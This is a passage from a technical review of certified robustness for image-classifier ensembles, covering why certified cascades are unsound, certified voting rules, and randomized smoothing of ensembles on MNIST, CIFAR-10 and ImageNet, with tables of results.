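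|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, l-infinity, 0.1 | Small, exact | 95.54% | 96.33% | 11.17% |
| MNIST, l-infinity, 0.1 | Small | 94.94% | 96.07% | 17.51% |
| MNIST, l-infinity, 0.1 | Large | 95.55% | 96.27% | 13.27% |
| MNIST, l-infinity, 0.3 | Small | 56.21% | 65.41% | 7.67% |
| MNIST, l-infinity, 0.3 | Large | 58.02% | 65.50% | 9.65% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 2/255 | Small | 46.43% | 56.65% | 50.13% |
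| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 2/255 | Large | 52.65% | 64.87% | 58.15% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 8/255 | Small | 20.58% | 28.32% | 23.79% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 8/255 | Large | 16.04% | 20.83% | 17.15% |
| MNIST, l2, 1.58 | Small, exact | 43.52% | 75.58% | 43.46% |
| MNIST, l2, 1.58 | Small | 43.34% | 74.66% | 45.73% |
| MNIST, l2, 1.58 | Large | 43.96% | 74.50% | 35.81% |
| CIFAR-10, l2, 36/255 | Small | 46.05% | 49.89% | 49.27% |
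| CIFAR-10, l2, 36/255 | Large | 50.26% | 58.72% | 57.17% |
| CIFAR-10, l2, 36/255 | Residual | 51.65% | 58.65% | 56.68% |

Every cascade lost some of its claimed accuracy, and the first cascade fell from 96.33% to at most 11.17%. Nearly all of its broken certificates were for images that the first member had correctly certified by itself, since that member accounts for 95.54 of the 96.33 points. The attack changes such an image so that the first member still labels it correctly but can no longer certify it. The cascade then uses the label from a later member, which was trained only on the few hard digits left over.

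A cascade's accuracy under attack is lower than its best member's certified accuracy in seven of the fifteen rows, all of them on MNIST, and in one of the seven the difference is six images in 10,000. The paper's summary goes further, stating that the cascade's accuracy is almost always lower.

Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on true robustness, so the seven rows show that those cascades are less robust than their best member. The other eight rows are inconclusive. For example, the large CIFAR-10 cascade at 2/255 is robust on at most 58.15% of the images, so its true robustness could be above or below the 52.65% that one member certifies. That member would also score above 52.65% under attack, because some of its uncertified answers are robust too. A better attack can also lower the upper limits. When Mangal and colleagues used the members' actual certificates instead of a quick substitute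 to guide the search, accuracy on small-network MNIST at 0.3 fell from 7.67% to 4.93%, though each batch took about 70 times as long.

At 2/255, a single large network of about 2.5 million weights is more robust than the five small networks by at least 2.5 points. The large network certifies 52.65% of the images. The small networks appeared to certify 56.65%, but they get at most 50.13% right under attack. The residual cascade with the best published result remains untested because the released files contain only one of its networks.

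### What a cascade can guarantee

If the first member were robust at radius 2ε around x, it would keep its certificate under any allowed perturbation, because the ε-ball around every point within ε of x lies inside the 2ε-ball around x.

Blum, Montasser and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting Barely Robust Learners*, turn this into a theorem about cascades. Each new member trains on the inputs where no earlier member is robust at 2ε, and it must be robust at 2ε on at least a share β of them. After T members, at most (1 − β)^T of all inputs remain uncovered. If each member also has a clean error of at most e on the inputs it trains for, the cascade's error under the worst perturbations of size ε is at most

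e/β + (1 − β)^T

With β = 10%, thirty members and e = 0.5%, the bound is 5% + 4.2%, or about 9%. An e that low is hard to achieve because certified networks misclassify far more than 0.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and here the requirement applies to the hard images left over.

Mangal and colleagues list this cascade as unsound, but the theorem bounds an average over the data, not the result on each input. The bound holds because the members are so rarely wrong on unmodified inputs. The counterexample from Mangal and colleagues applies only if one reads a member's certificate as a certificate for the cascade's answer at that input.

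Blum and colleagues also show that the larger radius is necessary when members are robust on half the data or less. They construct a problem in which members can have no clean error and be robust at radius ε on half the inputs, but no learning method gets the robust error below one half. When members are robust at radius ε on more than half the inputs, standard boosting works.

The logic of the attack implies a sound certificate for a single image x. If all members give x the same label and the last one certifies it, the attacker has no member to use. But a cascade that certifies this way can never certify more images than its last member does alone.

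### Several certificates for one network

Trying several certificates and keeping the best one is sound as long as they all concern the same classifier. Each certificate proves a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input with a different answer, so the largest bound is also valid. The classifier's answer doesn't depend on which certificate succeeds. A verifier that tries interval bounds first and uses slower methods only when those fail is therefore sound, although it resembles a cascade.

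Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2023), in *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness*, apply this to randomized smoothing. The usual formula for the certified radius uses only the winning label's share of the noisy copies, and it certifies nothing if that share is below one half. A second formula also uses the runner-up's share, so it can certify an image on which the winner has 45% and the runner-up 10%. Neither formula always gives the larger radius, so Cullen and colleagues compute both, along with a third of their own, and take the largest radius for each image. They report that their approach certifies 9% more samples when the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Taking the largest radius doesn't change the network's answers, so the clean error stays the same and the verified error can only improve.

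### A sound rule for votes

In a voting ensemble, members without a certificate still vote. Mangal and colleagues certify the winning label y at x if, for every rival label j,

certified votes for y > all uncertified votes + certified votes for j

The rule holds because members with a certificate at x keep their labels everywhere in the ball, so y keeps at least its certified votes. Only the uncertified members can switch, and at worst they all vote for the same rival. If y still wins, no allowed perturbation changes the result. With weighted votes, the rule compares total weights instead of counts. If the members' certificates are probabilistic, the chance that any of them is false is at most the sum of their individual chances of being false.

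Uncertified votes for y count against y under this rule. Suppose three of five members certify "cat", a fourth predicts "cat" without a certificate, and the fifth certifies "dog". The vote is certified, because 3 > 1 + 1. If one of the first three loses its certificate, the condition becomes 2 > 2 + 1, which fails although four members still predict "cat". The rule can't be relaxed without information about the members' internals, because their labels and certificates don't rule out a single perturbation that switches all the uncertified members to "dog". Certifying the average of the members' outputs with linear bounds can sometimes rule out such a perturbation.

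With three equal votes, the rule requires at least two members to certify the same label. Mangal and colleagues show what this allows with an example of 100 images, in which each member correctly certifies 50:

- member 1 certifies images 1 to 50
- member 2 certifies images 26 to 75
- member 3 certifies images 1 to 25 and 51 to 75

Each of the first 75 images has exactly two correct certificates, so the vote has a certified accuracy of 75%. This is the most that three such members can achieve, because they have 150 correct certificates between them and the vote needs two for each image it certifies.

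If each member certifies a different third of the images, every image gets one certified vote and two uncertified ones, so the vote certifies none of them. The table compares the two rules, assuming that no member certifies a wrong label.

| Where three members succeed | Each member | Cascade, claimed | Vote, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the same half of the images | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| On halves that overlap in pairs | 50% | 75% | 75% |
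| On separate thirds | 33% | 100% | 0% |

Independent members fall between these extremes. If each of three members certifies an image with probability p, independently of the others, at least two succeed with probability 3p² − 2p³. A vote therefore certifies 72% of images when each member certifies 65%, 50% when each certifies 50%, and 28% when each certifies 35%. Voting over independent members helps only when each certifies more than half of the images, which is also the threshold at which standard boosting starts to work. The CIFAR-10 members at 8/255 in the attack experiments certify far fewer than half.

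### Votes on real networks

Voting works badly with the networks from the original cascades. On MNIST at 0.1, an equal vote over the six small networks trained with exact bounds certified one test image (0.01%), while the best member alone certified 95.54%. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the vote over the four large networks certified 18.07%, while the best member certified 52.65%. Wong's training method pushes members to do well on different images, which is the worst case for a vote.

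Mangal and colleagues then trained three small networks for each setting on all the training images, so that the networks differed only in their random starting points and the randomness of training.

| Data, norm and ε | Certified accuracy, best member | Certified accuracy, equal vote | Clean error, best member | Clean error, equal vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, l-infinity, 0.1 (exact) | 95.61% | 95.56% | 0.98% | 0.84% |
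| MNIST, l-infinity, 0.1 | 94.94% | 94.46% | 1.21% | 1.22% |
| MNIST, l-infinity, 0.3 | 56.21% | 55.24% | 14.77% | 14.98% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 2/255 | 46.43% | 43.48% | 39.14% | 37.21% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 8/255 | 21.04% | 20.44% | 71.71% | 71.68% |
| MNIST, l2, 1.58 (exact) | 43.52% | 42.71% | 11.86% | 11.81% |
| MNIST, l2, 1.58 | 43.34% | 42.87% | 12.27% | 12.01% |
| CIFAR-10, l2, 36/255 | 46.05% | 37.07% | 45.61% | 42.60% |

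The vote certified fewer images than the best member in all eight settings. Clean error fell in six of them, by as much as 3 points on CIFAR-10, so voting on that dataset improves clean error but worsens verified error. The networks are small and use training methods from 2018, but a vote that certifies fewer images than one of its own members will not certify more than a larger network.

Mangal and colleagues attribute these results to too much overlap and almost no diversity among the members. That is plausible on MNIST at 0.1, but their CIFAR-10 figures suggest that the members do differ and that too often only one succeeds on an image. At 2/255, a cascade of the same three networks returned a correct certified label for 55.49% of the images, so at least that share had one or more correct certificates. Only 43.48% had two or more. Exactly one member therefore succeeded on at least 12%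 of the images, and the vote discarded its correct answer. In the l2 setting, the figure is at least 15%.

Learned weights didn't help either. Mangal and colleagues chose the weights to maximize certified accuracy on the training images, with a smooth function in place of the yes-or-no certificate. In all 23 settings, which covered both the original and the separately trained members, one member received at least 66% of the weight. A member with more than half of the weight decides the label and the certificate by itself, so each weighted vote only selected one member, and not always the best one. At 2/255, the method chose a separately trained network that certified 42.35%, although another certified 46.43%.

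### Votes whose members have different radii

The rule so far depends on whether each member has a certificate at one fixed ε. Many methods, including randomized smoothing and Lipschitz bounds, instead give a radius for each image, and a vote can use these radii directly.

Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, combine certified answers by vote for problems with two classes. A decision stump compares one feature of the input with a threshold and returns one of two values. Each member of the vote is an average of many stumps, smoothed with random noise. Because each stump uses a single feature, their method can compute the effect of the noise exactly instead of sampling it, so the certified radii are deterministic.

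To find the radius of the vote, the members' radii are sorted from largest to smallest and their weights are added in that order. The radius at which the sum first exceeds half of the total weight is certified for the vote. Suppose three members agree on a label, with radii 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 and weights 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. The sum is 0.4 after the first member and 0.75 after the second, so the vote's radius is 0.5. Up to that distance, the first two members' answers can't change, and together they outvote the third. Members that vote for a different label add nothing to the sum. If an odd number of members have equal weights and all agree, the vote's radius is the median of their radii.

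With more than two classes, the vote's certified radius is the largest r at which the vote still passes the earlier rule when members whose radius is below r are treated as uncertified.

Horváth and colleagues trained the members by a form of boosting. After each round, they increased the weight of the training images that weren't yet certifiably correct, and based the weight of each member's vote on its certified accuracy. They compared this ensemble with a single average of independently trained stumps on three image tasks, with two norms each. Certified accuracy was higher with boosting in five of the six comparisons and the same in the sixth. The largest gain was in telling handwritten 1s from 5s at an l2 radius of 0.8, where certified accuracy rose from 91.6% to 96.3% and clean error fell from 4.2% to 0.8%.

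This training, unlike the cascade's, keeps the images that earlier members certify, so the members can still do well on the same images. The tasks also suit a vote, since a single average of stumps already certified more than 80% of the images in all six comparisons. But the boosted vote contains several such averages, and Horváth and colleagues don't compare it with a single average of the same total size.

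## Smoothing an ensemble with random noise

Randomized smoothing can certify an ensemble whose members have no certificates of their own. The certificate depends on how consistently the ensemble as a whole gives the right answer on noisy copies of an image.

### From noisy copies to a certified radius

The classifier that labels the noisy copies is the base classifier. The noise is Gaussian, with the same standard deviation σ for every pixel value, and the smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier gives most often. Suppose class A gets a share of at least p_A over all possible noisy copies, and no other class gets more than p_B, which is no larger than p_A. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the smoothed classifier then returns A at every point closer to the image, in l2 distance, than

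R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1.

With two classes, the formula gives the distance from the image to the boundary of the base classifier that is easiest to overturn for a given p_A. That boundary is flat and perpendicular to the attacker's shift, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies along with the image. The noise in that direction is normal with standard deviation σ, so the boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from the image. A shift of that length puts half of the copies on the wrong side. Since such a base classifier is possible, p_A alone can't justify a larger radius.

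Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the certification procedure estimates it by sampling. The settings below are the usual ones.

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent answer as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get the candidate label. Reusing the first 100 would favor the candidate, because they selected it.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound on p_A that is wrong with a probability of at most α = 0.001.
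4. If the lower bound exceeds one half, return the candidate with the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise, abstain.

The last step sets p_B to one minus the lower bound, which reduces the theorem's formula to a single term. For example, with σ = 0.5 and a lower bound of 0.8, the certified radius is 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.42.

The number of copies also limits the radius. If all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound is α^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.81σ. So no image can have a certified radius above 0.95 at σ = 0.25 or above 1.91 at σ = 0.5. More noise raises this limit but makes the copies harder to classify.

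Cohen and colleagues used the method on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and certified 49% of test images at an l2 radius of 0.5. No other certified defense was feasible on ImageNet at the time.

### Why averaging makes the answers steadier

Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021) tested ensembles as base classifiers in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*. The networks in each ensemble share an architecture and training method and differ only in their random seeds. The ensemble averages its networks' scores on each noisy copy and picks the class with the highest average. The procedure above is otherwise the same as for a single network.

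Their explanation concerns the variance of the margin. Take one image and one rival class, and suppose that over the noisy copies each member's margin has mean m and variance s². Let z be the correlation between any two members' margins. The average of k members still has mean m. Its variance adds up k variances and k(k − 1) covariances and divides the total by k²:

(k × s² + k(k − 1) × z × s²) / k² = s² × (1 + z(k − 1)) / k

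As k grows, the ratio (1 + z(k − 1))/k falls toward z, so even infinitely many members can remove only a share 1 − z of the variance. The share that k members remove is

1 − (1 + z(k − 1))/k = (1 − z) × (k − 1)/k

An ensemble of k members therefore achieves (k − 1)/k of the possible reduction, which is 67% with three members, 80% with five and 90% with ten. The correlation z determines the size of the possible reduction but doesn't affect this fraction, as long as the members aren't identical.

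Suppose the margin is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 1.5, σ = 0.5, and z = 0.5. With only one rival class, a copy gets the right label whenever the margin is positive, and the radius is 0.5 times the mean divided by the standard deviation. The table ignores sampling error.

| Members | Variance ratio | Standard deviation | Copies labeled correctly | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 74.8% | 0.33 |
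| 3 | 0.67 | 1.22 | 79.3% | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 1.16 | 80.5% | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 1.11 | 81.6% | 0.45 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 1.06 | 82.7% | 0.47 |

The effect reverses when the average prediction is wrong, because averaging concentrates the margins around their mean even when that mean is negative. If the mean margin is −1, a single network labels 25.2% of the noisy copies correctly, while an ensemble of five networks labels only 19.5% correctly. The certified radius of the wrong label rises from 0.33 to 0.43.

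Horváth and colleagues also derive a bound that doesn't assume normal margins. By Chebyshev's inequality, the share of correct copies is at least one minus the sum, over all rival classes, of the margin's variance divided by its squared mean. With five members in the example, this gives 1 − 1.35, which is below zero and therefore uninformative. The bound becomes useful only when the mean margin is well above one standard deviation.

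Their full model splits the variance into two parts. One comes from the randomness of training, which gives each network a different margin on the unmodified image. The other comes from the network's response to the noise. Each part has its own correlation, and the formula applies to both. Once an ensemble is trained, the first part is fixed and only the second varies between noisy copies of the image. The model therefore predicts what to expect before training, not a particular ensemble's radius on a particular image.

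A test of the model's assumptions used 50 small networks and 100 images, each with 1,000 noisy copies. The fit was very close at σ = 0.25 and looser at σ = 1, where the networks' response to the noise is no longer nearly linear.

### Average first, then smooth

One could also smooth each member separately and then average the results. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Smoothed Weighted Ensembling* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2020) treats this as equivalent to smoothing the ensemble, because the expectation of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expectations. The two are equivalent if smoothing means averaging class probabilities over the noise. But the order matters in the procedure from Cohen and colleagues, which picks the top class on each noisy copy of the input and then counts those labels.

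Suppose three equally confident members choose between two classes, and each labels 70% of the noisy copies correctly, independently of the others. If the ensemble combines their outputs on each copy, it is correct whenever at least two members are, which happens on 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ = 78.4% of the copies. If each member is smoothed first, the average probability of the correct class is still 70%. At σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.39 when the members are combined first and 0.26 when they are smoothed first.

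Real members make many of their errors on the same copies, which narrows the difference. If the three members always agreed, both orders would give 70%. Combining on each copy is worse when the members are usually wrong. If each member is correct on 40% of copies and their errors are independent, the majority is correct on only 35.2%.

Averaging smoothed members has much the same weakness as interval bounds. It keeps one summary for each member and discards the record of which noisy copies that member misclassified, so the other members can't outweigh its errors on those copies. When every member's share is above one half, the radius computed from the average share can't exceed the mean of the members' radii, because Φ⁻¹ curves upward in that range.

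### Gains over a single member

For the main experiment on CIFAR-10, Horváth and colleagues used ten copies of ResNet110, a residual network with 110 layers and 1.7 million weights. They compared three training methods. Gaussian training adds noise to the training images. Consistency training also penalizes a network when its predictions change between noisy copies of the same image. SmoothAdv combines the noise with adversarial training. The table shows the average certified radius of one network and of ten.

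| Training | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.450 to 0.541 (+20%) | 0.535 to 0.648 (+21%) | 0.532 to 0.607 (+14%) |
| Consistency | 0.546 to 0.583 (+7%) | 0.708 to 0.756 (+7%) | 0.778 to 0.809 (+4%) |
| SmoothAdv | 0.527 to 0.560 (+6%) | 0.707 to 0.730 (+3%) | 0.844 to 0.855 (+1%) |

The ensemble is better in all nine cases, but the gain depends heavily on the training method. The paper's summary reports gains of 5% to 21%, which leaves out the smallest ones. Gaussian training produces the weakest single networks, and these improve the most from averaging. The other methods presumably leave less variance to remove, since they already train each network to make consistent predictions under noise.

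Training one network better also helps more than adding nine networks with Gaussian training. At σ = 0.5, ten Gaussian networks reach 0.648, while one Consistency network reaches 0.708. The ten networks take about 17 hours to train on one graphics card, and the single network takes 3.3 hours. At σ = 0.25 the results are nearly equal, with 0.541 for the ten networks and 0.546 for the single one. At σ = 1 the single network scores much higher.

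The gains are larger at radius 1 than at radius 0. With Gaussian training at σ = 0.5, certified accuracy rises from 65.8% to 69.0% at radius 0 and from 22.0% to 29.8% at radius 1. With Consistency, it rises from 63.2% to 65.0% and from 36.0% to 38.6% at the same radii. Accuracy at radius 0 counts an abstention as an error, so it is nearly one minus the clean error. Averaging therefore reduces both clean and verified error with these two methods. With SmoothAdv, accuracy at radius 0 differs by only one image (52.6% and 52.4%), and accuracy at radius 1 rises from 37.2% to 38.8%.

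These percentages come from only 500 test images, so 1.6 points is eight images. The single network is the best of the ten on another 500 test images, so it is a reasonably strong baseline. To measure the effect of random seeds, Horváth and colleagues trained 50 networks of the smaller ResNet20 design, with 0.27 million weights each, and grouped them into ten ensembles of five. With Consistency training at σ = 0.25, the average certified radius was 0.520 for the single networks, with a standard deviation of 0.005, and 0.545 for the ensembles, with a standard deviation of 0.002. The gain from averaging is about five times the standard deviation among single networks, so differences between seeds can't explain it.

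The ResNet20 results also test the (k − 1)/k rule. The next table shows how much of the improvement from one network to fifty is reached with three, five and ten networks. The predicted figure is the share of the variance reduction, which should roughly match the share of the gain in radius.

| Members | Predicted | Gaussian, σ = 0.25 | Gaussian, σ = 1 | Consistency, σ = 0.25 | Consistency, σ = 1 |
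|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 63% | 69% | 70% | 65% |
| 5 | 82% | 80% | 88% | 83% | 71% |
| 10 | 92% | 92% | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The rule fits well, given that the whole Consistency gain at σ = 0.25 is only 0.023. Enlarging an ensemble beyond five or ten members of the same kind helps little.

On ImageNet, Horváth and colleagues averaged three ResNet50 networks with 25.6 million weights each. At σ = 1, the average certified radius rose from 0.856 for the best single network to 0.968 for the ensemble with Gaussian training, from 1.022 to 1.108 with Consistency, and from 1.011 to 1.065 with SmoothAdv. The paper's main results give 0.875 for the single Gaussian network, which would reduce the Gaussian gain from 13% to 11%. They chose the best single network using the test images, which favors the single network.

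The SmoothAdv members on ImageNet were each trained against attacks of a different size, so they differ in more than their seeds. Their ensemble has a larger average certified radius than any member, but at radius 0 it certifies 38.6% of the images, while the best member certifies 40.6%. A similar problem appeared on CIFAR-10 with members from different training methods. At σ = 0.25, a Consistency network and a SmoothAdv network had average certified radii of 0.546 and 0.542 alone and 0.572 together. A third network, trained with MACER, a method that maximizes an estimate of the certified radius, had only 0.518 alone, and adding it lowered the ensemble's average to 0.567.

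How the members are combined matters much less. With ten Gaussian ResNet110 networks at σ = 0.25, averaging the scores gave an average certified radius of 0.541, averaging probabilities gave 0.540, and learned weights gave 0.538. Counting the members' votes on each copy gave 0.529, perhaps because a vote ignores how confident each member is. None of these rules requires certifying the members, so voting here avoids the strict condition that often made certified votes fail.

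An ensemble can also be built from a single classifier. Horváth and colleagues put four different denoisers, networks that remove noise from an image, in front of one ordinary ResNet110 and averaged the four resulting scores. The average certified radius rose from 0.378 to 0.445, but accuracy at radius 0 fell from 76.4% to 75.2%. Ensembling also extends to other norms. With uniform noise and l1 certificates on CIFAR-10, three ResNet20 networks improved the average certified radius from 0.571 to 0.610.

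### More networks or more noisy copies

An ensemble of ten networks needs ten forward passes for each noisy copy, and a single network could use those passes to classify ten times as many copies. More copies bring the lower bound closer to the true p_A, while more networks change p_A itself. For one randomly chosen image, the variance model from Horváth and colleagues predicts that using 50 networks increases the expected radius by 191%. Keeping one network and raising the number of copies from 1,000 to 50,000 increases it by only 28%.

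They then measured the average certified radius at equal numbers of passes, with σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and σ = 1 on ImageNet. The ensembles used 100,000 copies per image.

| Data and training | One network, 100,000 copies | One network, as many passes as the ensemble | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian, ten members | 0.535 | 0.552 | 0.648 |
| CIFAR-10, Consistency, ten members | 0.708 | 0.752 | 0.756 |
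| ImageNet, Consistency, three members | 1.022 | 1.060 | 1.108 |

Most of the ensemble's advantage remains with Gaussian training, but with Consistency training on CIFAR-10 it falls from 0.048 to 0.004. It shrinks because using a million copies raises the largest radius the single network can certify from 1.91 to about 2.17. The single network then certifies 14.6% of the images at radius 2, where the ensemble can't certify any. The ensemble still certifies more images at every reported radius up to 1.75, for example 38.6% against 36.4% at radius 1.

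A million copies are a poor use of compute for someone who needs a radius of 2, because the Consistency network trained with σ = 1 certifies 17.4% of the images at that radius with only 100,000 copies. The ensemble therefore remains the better use of the extra passes at radii suited to the noise level, though with good training its advantage at most radii is only 2 or 3 points.

Adding copies also barely changes the smoothed classifier's answers, so it does little to reduce clean error. But the ensembles still have three or ten times as many weights as the single network.

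### Reducing the cost of certification

Certifying the 500 CIFAR-10 images took 4.1 hours (about 30 seconds per image) with one ResNet110 and 41 hours (about 5 minutes per image) with an ensemble of ten. Horváth and colleagues propose two ways to make certification faster.

Adaptive sampling applies when the user needs a certificate for one preset radius r. It classifies noisy copies of the image in up to four stages of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000, with new copies at each stage. After each stage, it computes a lower bound on p_A and certifies the image if the bound is high enough for r. In the first three stages it also computes an upper bound. If that is too low for r, it stops without certifying the image, and otherwise an uncertified image moves to the next stage. Since four tests give four chances of a false certificate, each lower bound may be wrong with a probability of at most α/4.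 The last stage uses 120,000 copies instead of 100,000 to make up for this stricter requirement.

For r = σ = 0.25, an image needs a p_A of at least 84.1% to be certified. The procedure can certify an image after the first 100 copies if 96 of them get the candidate label, and it stops without certifying it if about 70 or fewer do. With a single Consistency ResNet110, 100 copies were enough to decide 85% of the images.

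The other method, consensus stopping, runs fewer networks on each noisy copy. It orders the members by their accuracy on noisy held-out images and runs the first K. If they agree, it skips the rest and returns the class with the highest average score among those K. With K = 5 out of ten ResNet110 networks at σ = 0.25, the average certified radius stayed at 0.583 and certification was 1.6 times faster. With K = 2, certification was 3.3 times faster and the ensemble kept 81% of its gain over a single network.

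This method is sound, although it resembles a cascade. The stopping rule depends only on the current noisy copy, so the members and the rule together form one base classifier, to which the theorem applies. The unsound cascade instead used a member's certificate as a certificate for the whole ensemble.

The table shows the two methods combined, for ten Consistency networks at σ = 0.25. The full procedure certifies 70.4%, 60.4% and 51.6% at these radii, so the savings do not reduce accuracy.

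| Radius | Certified accuracy | Reduction in noisy copies | Reduction in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 70.4% | 55-fold | 67-fold |
| 0.50 | 60.6% | 18-fold | 25-fold |
| 0.75 | 52.0% | 6-fold | 10-fold |

Horváth and colleagues point out that the ensemble can now be faster to certify than a single network certified with the standard procedure. At radius 0.25, the ensemble takes about 4.4 seconds per image and the single network takes 30. But a single network can also use adaptive sampling, which makes it 35 times faster at that radius and reduces its time to less than a second. When both use the available shortcuts, the ensemble of ten networks takes about five times as long as the single network and certifies 70.4% of the images, compared with 66.0%.

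### Weighted ensembles and the strength of their certificates

Liu and colleagues had combined smoothing with ensembles a year earlier, under the name SWEEN. The networks in an ensemble can have different architectures, so they learn a weight for each one. They freeze the trained networks and choose the weights that minimize the ensemble's ordinary classification loss on a set of images with added noise. This optimization has only one unknown per network and took about 1.5 minutes for three networks.

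Liu and colleagues also prove that, with enough members, the best weighting comes arbitrarily close to the best possible mixture of networks from the same training distribution. The required number of members grows as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the allowed shortfall. Ignoring constants, a shortfall of 0.1 would take 10,000 networks, so the theorem can't explain the results with three or six. They acknowledge that the theory needs many members and rely on experiments for ensembles of practical size.

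The results below are for CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5.

| Members | Training | Average certified radius, best member | Average certified radius, SWEEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, 26 and 32 | Gaussian | 0.556 | 0.630 |
| Six, from ResNet20 to ResNet110 | Gaussian | 0.574 | 0.680 |
| Eight ResNet110 | Gaussian | 0.581 | 0.691 |
| ResNet20, 26 and 32 | MACER | 0.685 | 0.727 |
| Six, from ResNet20 to ResNet110 | MACER | 0.701 | 0.751 |

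Combining the eight ResNet110 networks gave a score 19% higher than the best single network's, close to the 21% gain that Horváth and colleagues later found with ten networks. The gain is again smaller with stronger training. At σ = 1, combining the three small MACER networks raised the score only from 0.793 to 0.796. On ImageNet, combining three ResNet50 networks with Gaussian training raised it from 0.727 to 0.816 at σ = 0.5.

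The three small networks have 1.1 million weights in total. With MACER training, their average (0.727) is about the same as the published result for one ResNet110 with 1.7 million weights (0.726).

Under its own stopping rule, SWEEN runs the members in order of their weights and stops when the leading class is clear enough. With six members at σ = 0.5, this reduced the passes per image from 600,600 to about 350,000 and lowered the average certified radius from 0.680 to 0.672.

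Horváth and colleagues chose not to compare their results with SWEEN's. They object that Liu and colleagues neither account for sampling uncertainty nor correct for multiple tests. So in their view, SWEEN's results describe robustness over the data as a whole and don't give a high-confidence certificate for each image.

The objection would be right if Liu and colleagues had estimated each smoothed member separately and added up the estimates, as their equation suggests, since any estimate could be wrong. But they report certifying all results with Cohen and colleagues' procedure, using 100,000 noisy copies and α = 0.001. If they ran it on the averaged networks, it tested only one classifier per image and needed no correction, so each certificate is as strong as those of Horváth and colleagues. Liu and colleagues' stopping rule doesn't change this, because it too depends only on the noisy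 copy.

### A recent ensemble with varied noise

*CEAR* combines three earlier defenses in an ensemble: training on noisy images, distillation, and adding noise to the input at test time. For the distillation, it trains a teacher network on clean images, then trains students on noisy images to reproduce the teacher's class probabilities. To make the five students in an ensemble more different, it softens the teacher's probabilities to a different degree for each student and gives each its own noise level, which differs from σ by a random amount of up to half of σ.

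There are two main ways to combine the students. One is to average their probabilities, weighting each student by its certified accuracy on validation images. The other is to take the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to the students' probability vectors. A single outlier can't move it far. With either method, the ensemble assigns one label to each noisy copy before the labels are counted, so the smoothing theorem applies.

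The experiments cover MNIST with small convolutional networks, CIFAR-10 with ResNet110, and TinyImageNet with the smaller ResNet18. The only baselines are one smoothed network and SWEEN. In most settings, some version of *CEAR* certifies more images than either baseline. For instance, on TinyImageNet at σ = 0.25 and radius 0.5, the weighted version certifies 17% of images, while each baseline certifies 9%.

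Varying the noise helps mainly at larger radii. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, it raises the weighted version's certified accuracy at radius 1 from 15% to 20%, but with σ = 0.25, it lowers certified accuracy at radius 0.25 from 65% to 63%.

The single network's TinyImageNet figures at radius 0.4 and radius 0.5 can't both be right. It certifies 7% of the images at 0.4 and 9% at 0.5, but every image certified at the larger radius is also certified at the smaller one. A CIFAR-10 figure also looks doubtful. With σ = 0.5, one version certifies 5% of the images at radius 2, where every other entry is zero, even on the much easier MNIST. With α = 0.001, certifying a radius of 2 would take about 218,000 noisy copies of an image, all given the same label. The paper doesn't state α or the number of copies.

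The baselines are also weak. The table compares the CIFAR-10 results with earlier ones at the same noise levels and radii. For *CEAR*, it shows the best version in each column.

| Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 | σ = 0.25, radius 0.5 | σ = 0.5, radius 1 | σ = 1, radius 1 | σ = 1, radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, in *CEAR* | 37% | 15% | 11% | 1% |
| SWEEN, in *CEAR* | 46% | 20% | 16% | 4% |
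| Five students, in *CEAR* | 51% | 25% | 20% | 8% |
| One Gaussian ResNet110, in Liu and colleagues | 50.8% | 25.0% | 24.6% | 6.7% |
| SWEEN with six members, in Liu and colleagues | 59.5% | 31.0% | 27.3% | 9.2% |
| One Consistency ResNet110, in Horváth and colleagues | 57.2% | 36.0% | 28.0% | 17.4% |

The five students do about as well as the single ResNet110 that Liu and colleagues trained in 2020 with only added noise. The Consistency network beats the students by 6 to 11 points. The three papers may have used different test images, and the Consistency figures come from only 500 images, but sampling error of about 2 points is too small to explain these gaps.

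## When an average is more robust than its members, and when it is less

When every member of an ensemble already has a certificate, averaging their scores could enlarge or shrink those certificates. In *Certifying Ensembles*, Petrov, Eiras and colleagues (2023) worked out when each happens and concluded that an average beats its best member only under strict conditions, and then usually by little. But this conclusion applies to one input at a time, so it is weaker evidence about verified error over a test set than it first seems.

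### From the prediction gap to a certificate

Suppose that no class score can change by more than L times the size of the perturbation. At worst, the highest score falls by that amount while the runner-up rises by as much, so the answer is safe up to the radius

R = prediction gap / 2L

The earlier formula for the l2 norm has √2 × L in the denominator. There, L limits how far the whole vector of scores can move, so two scores can't both move by the full amount. For the l-infinity norm, the general theorem in Brau and colleagues also gives 2L.

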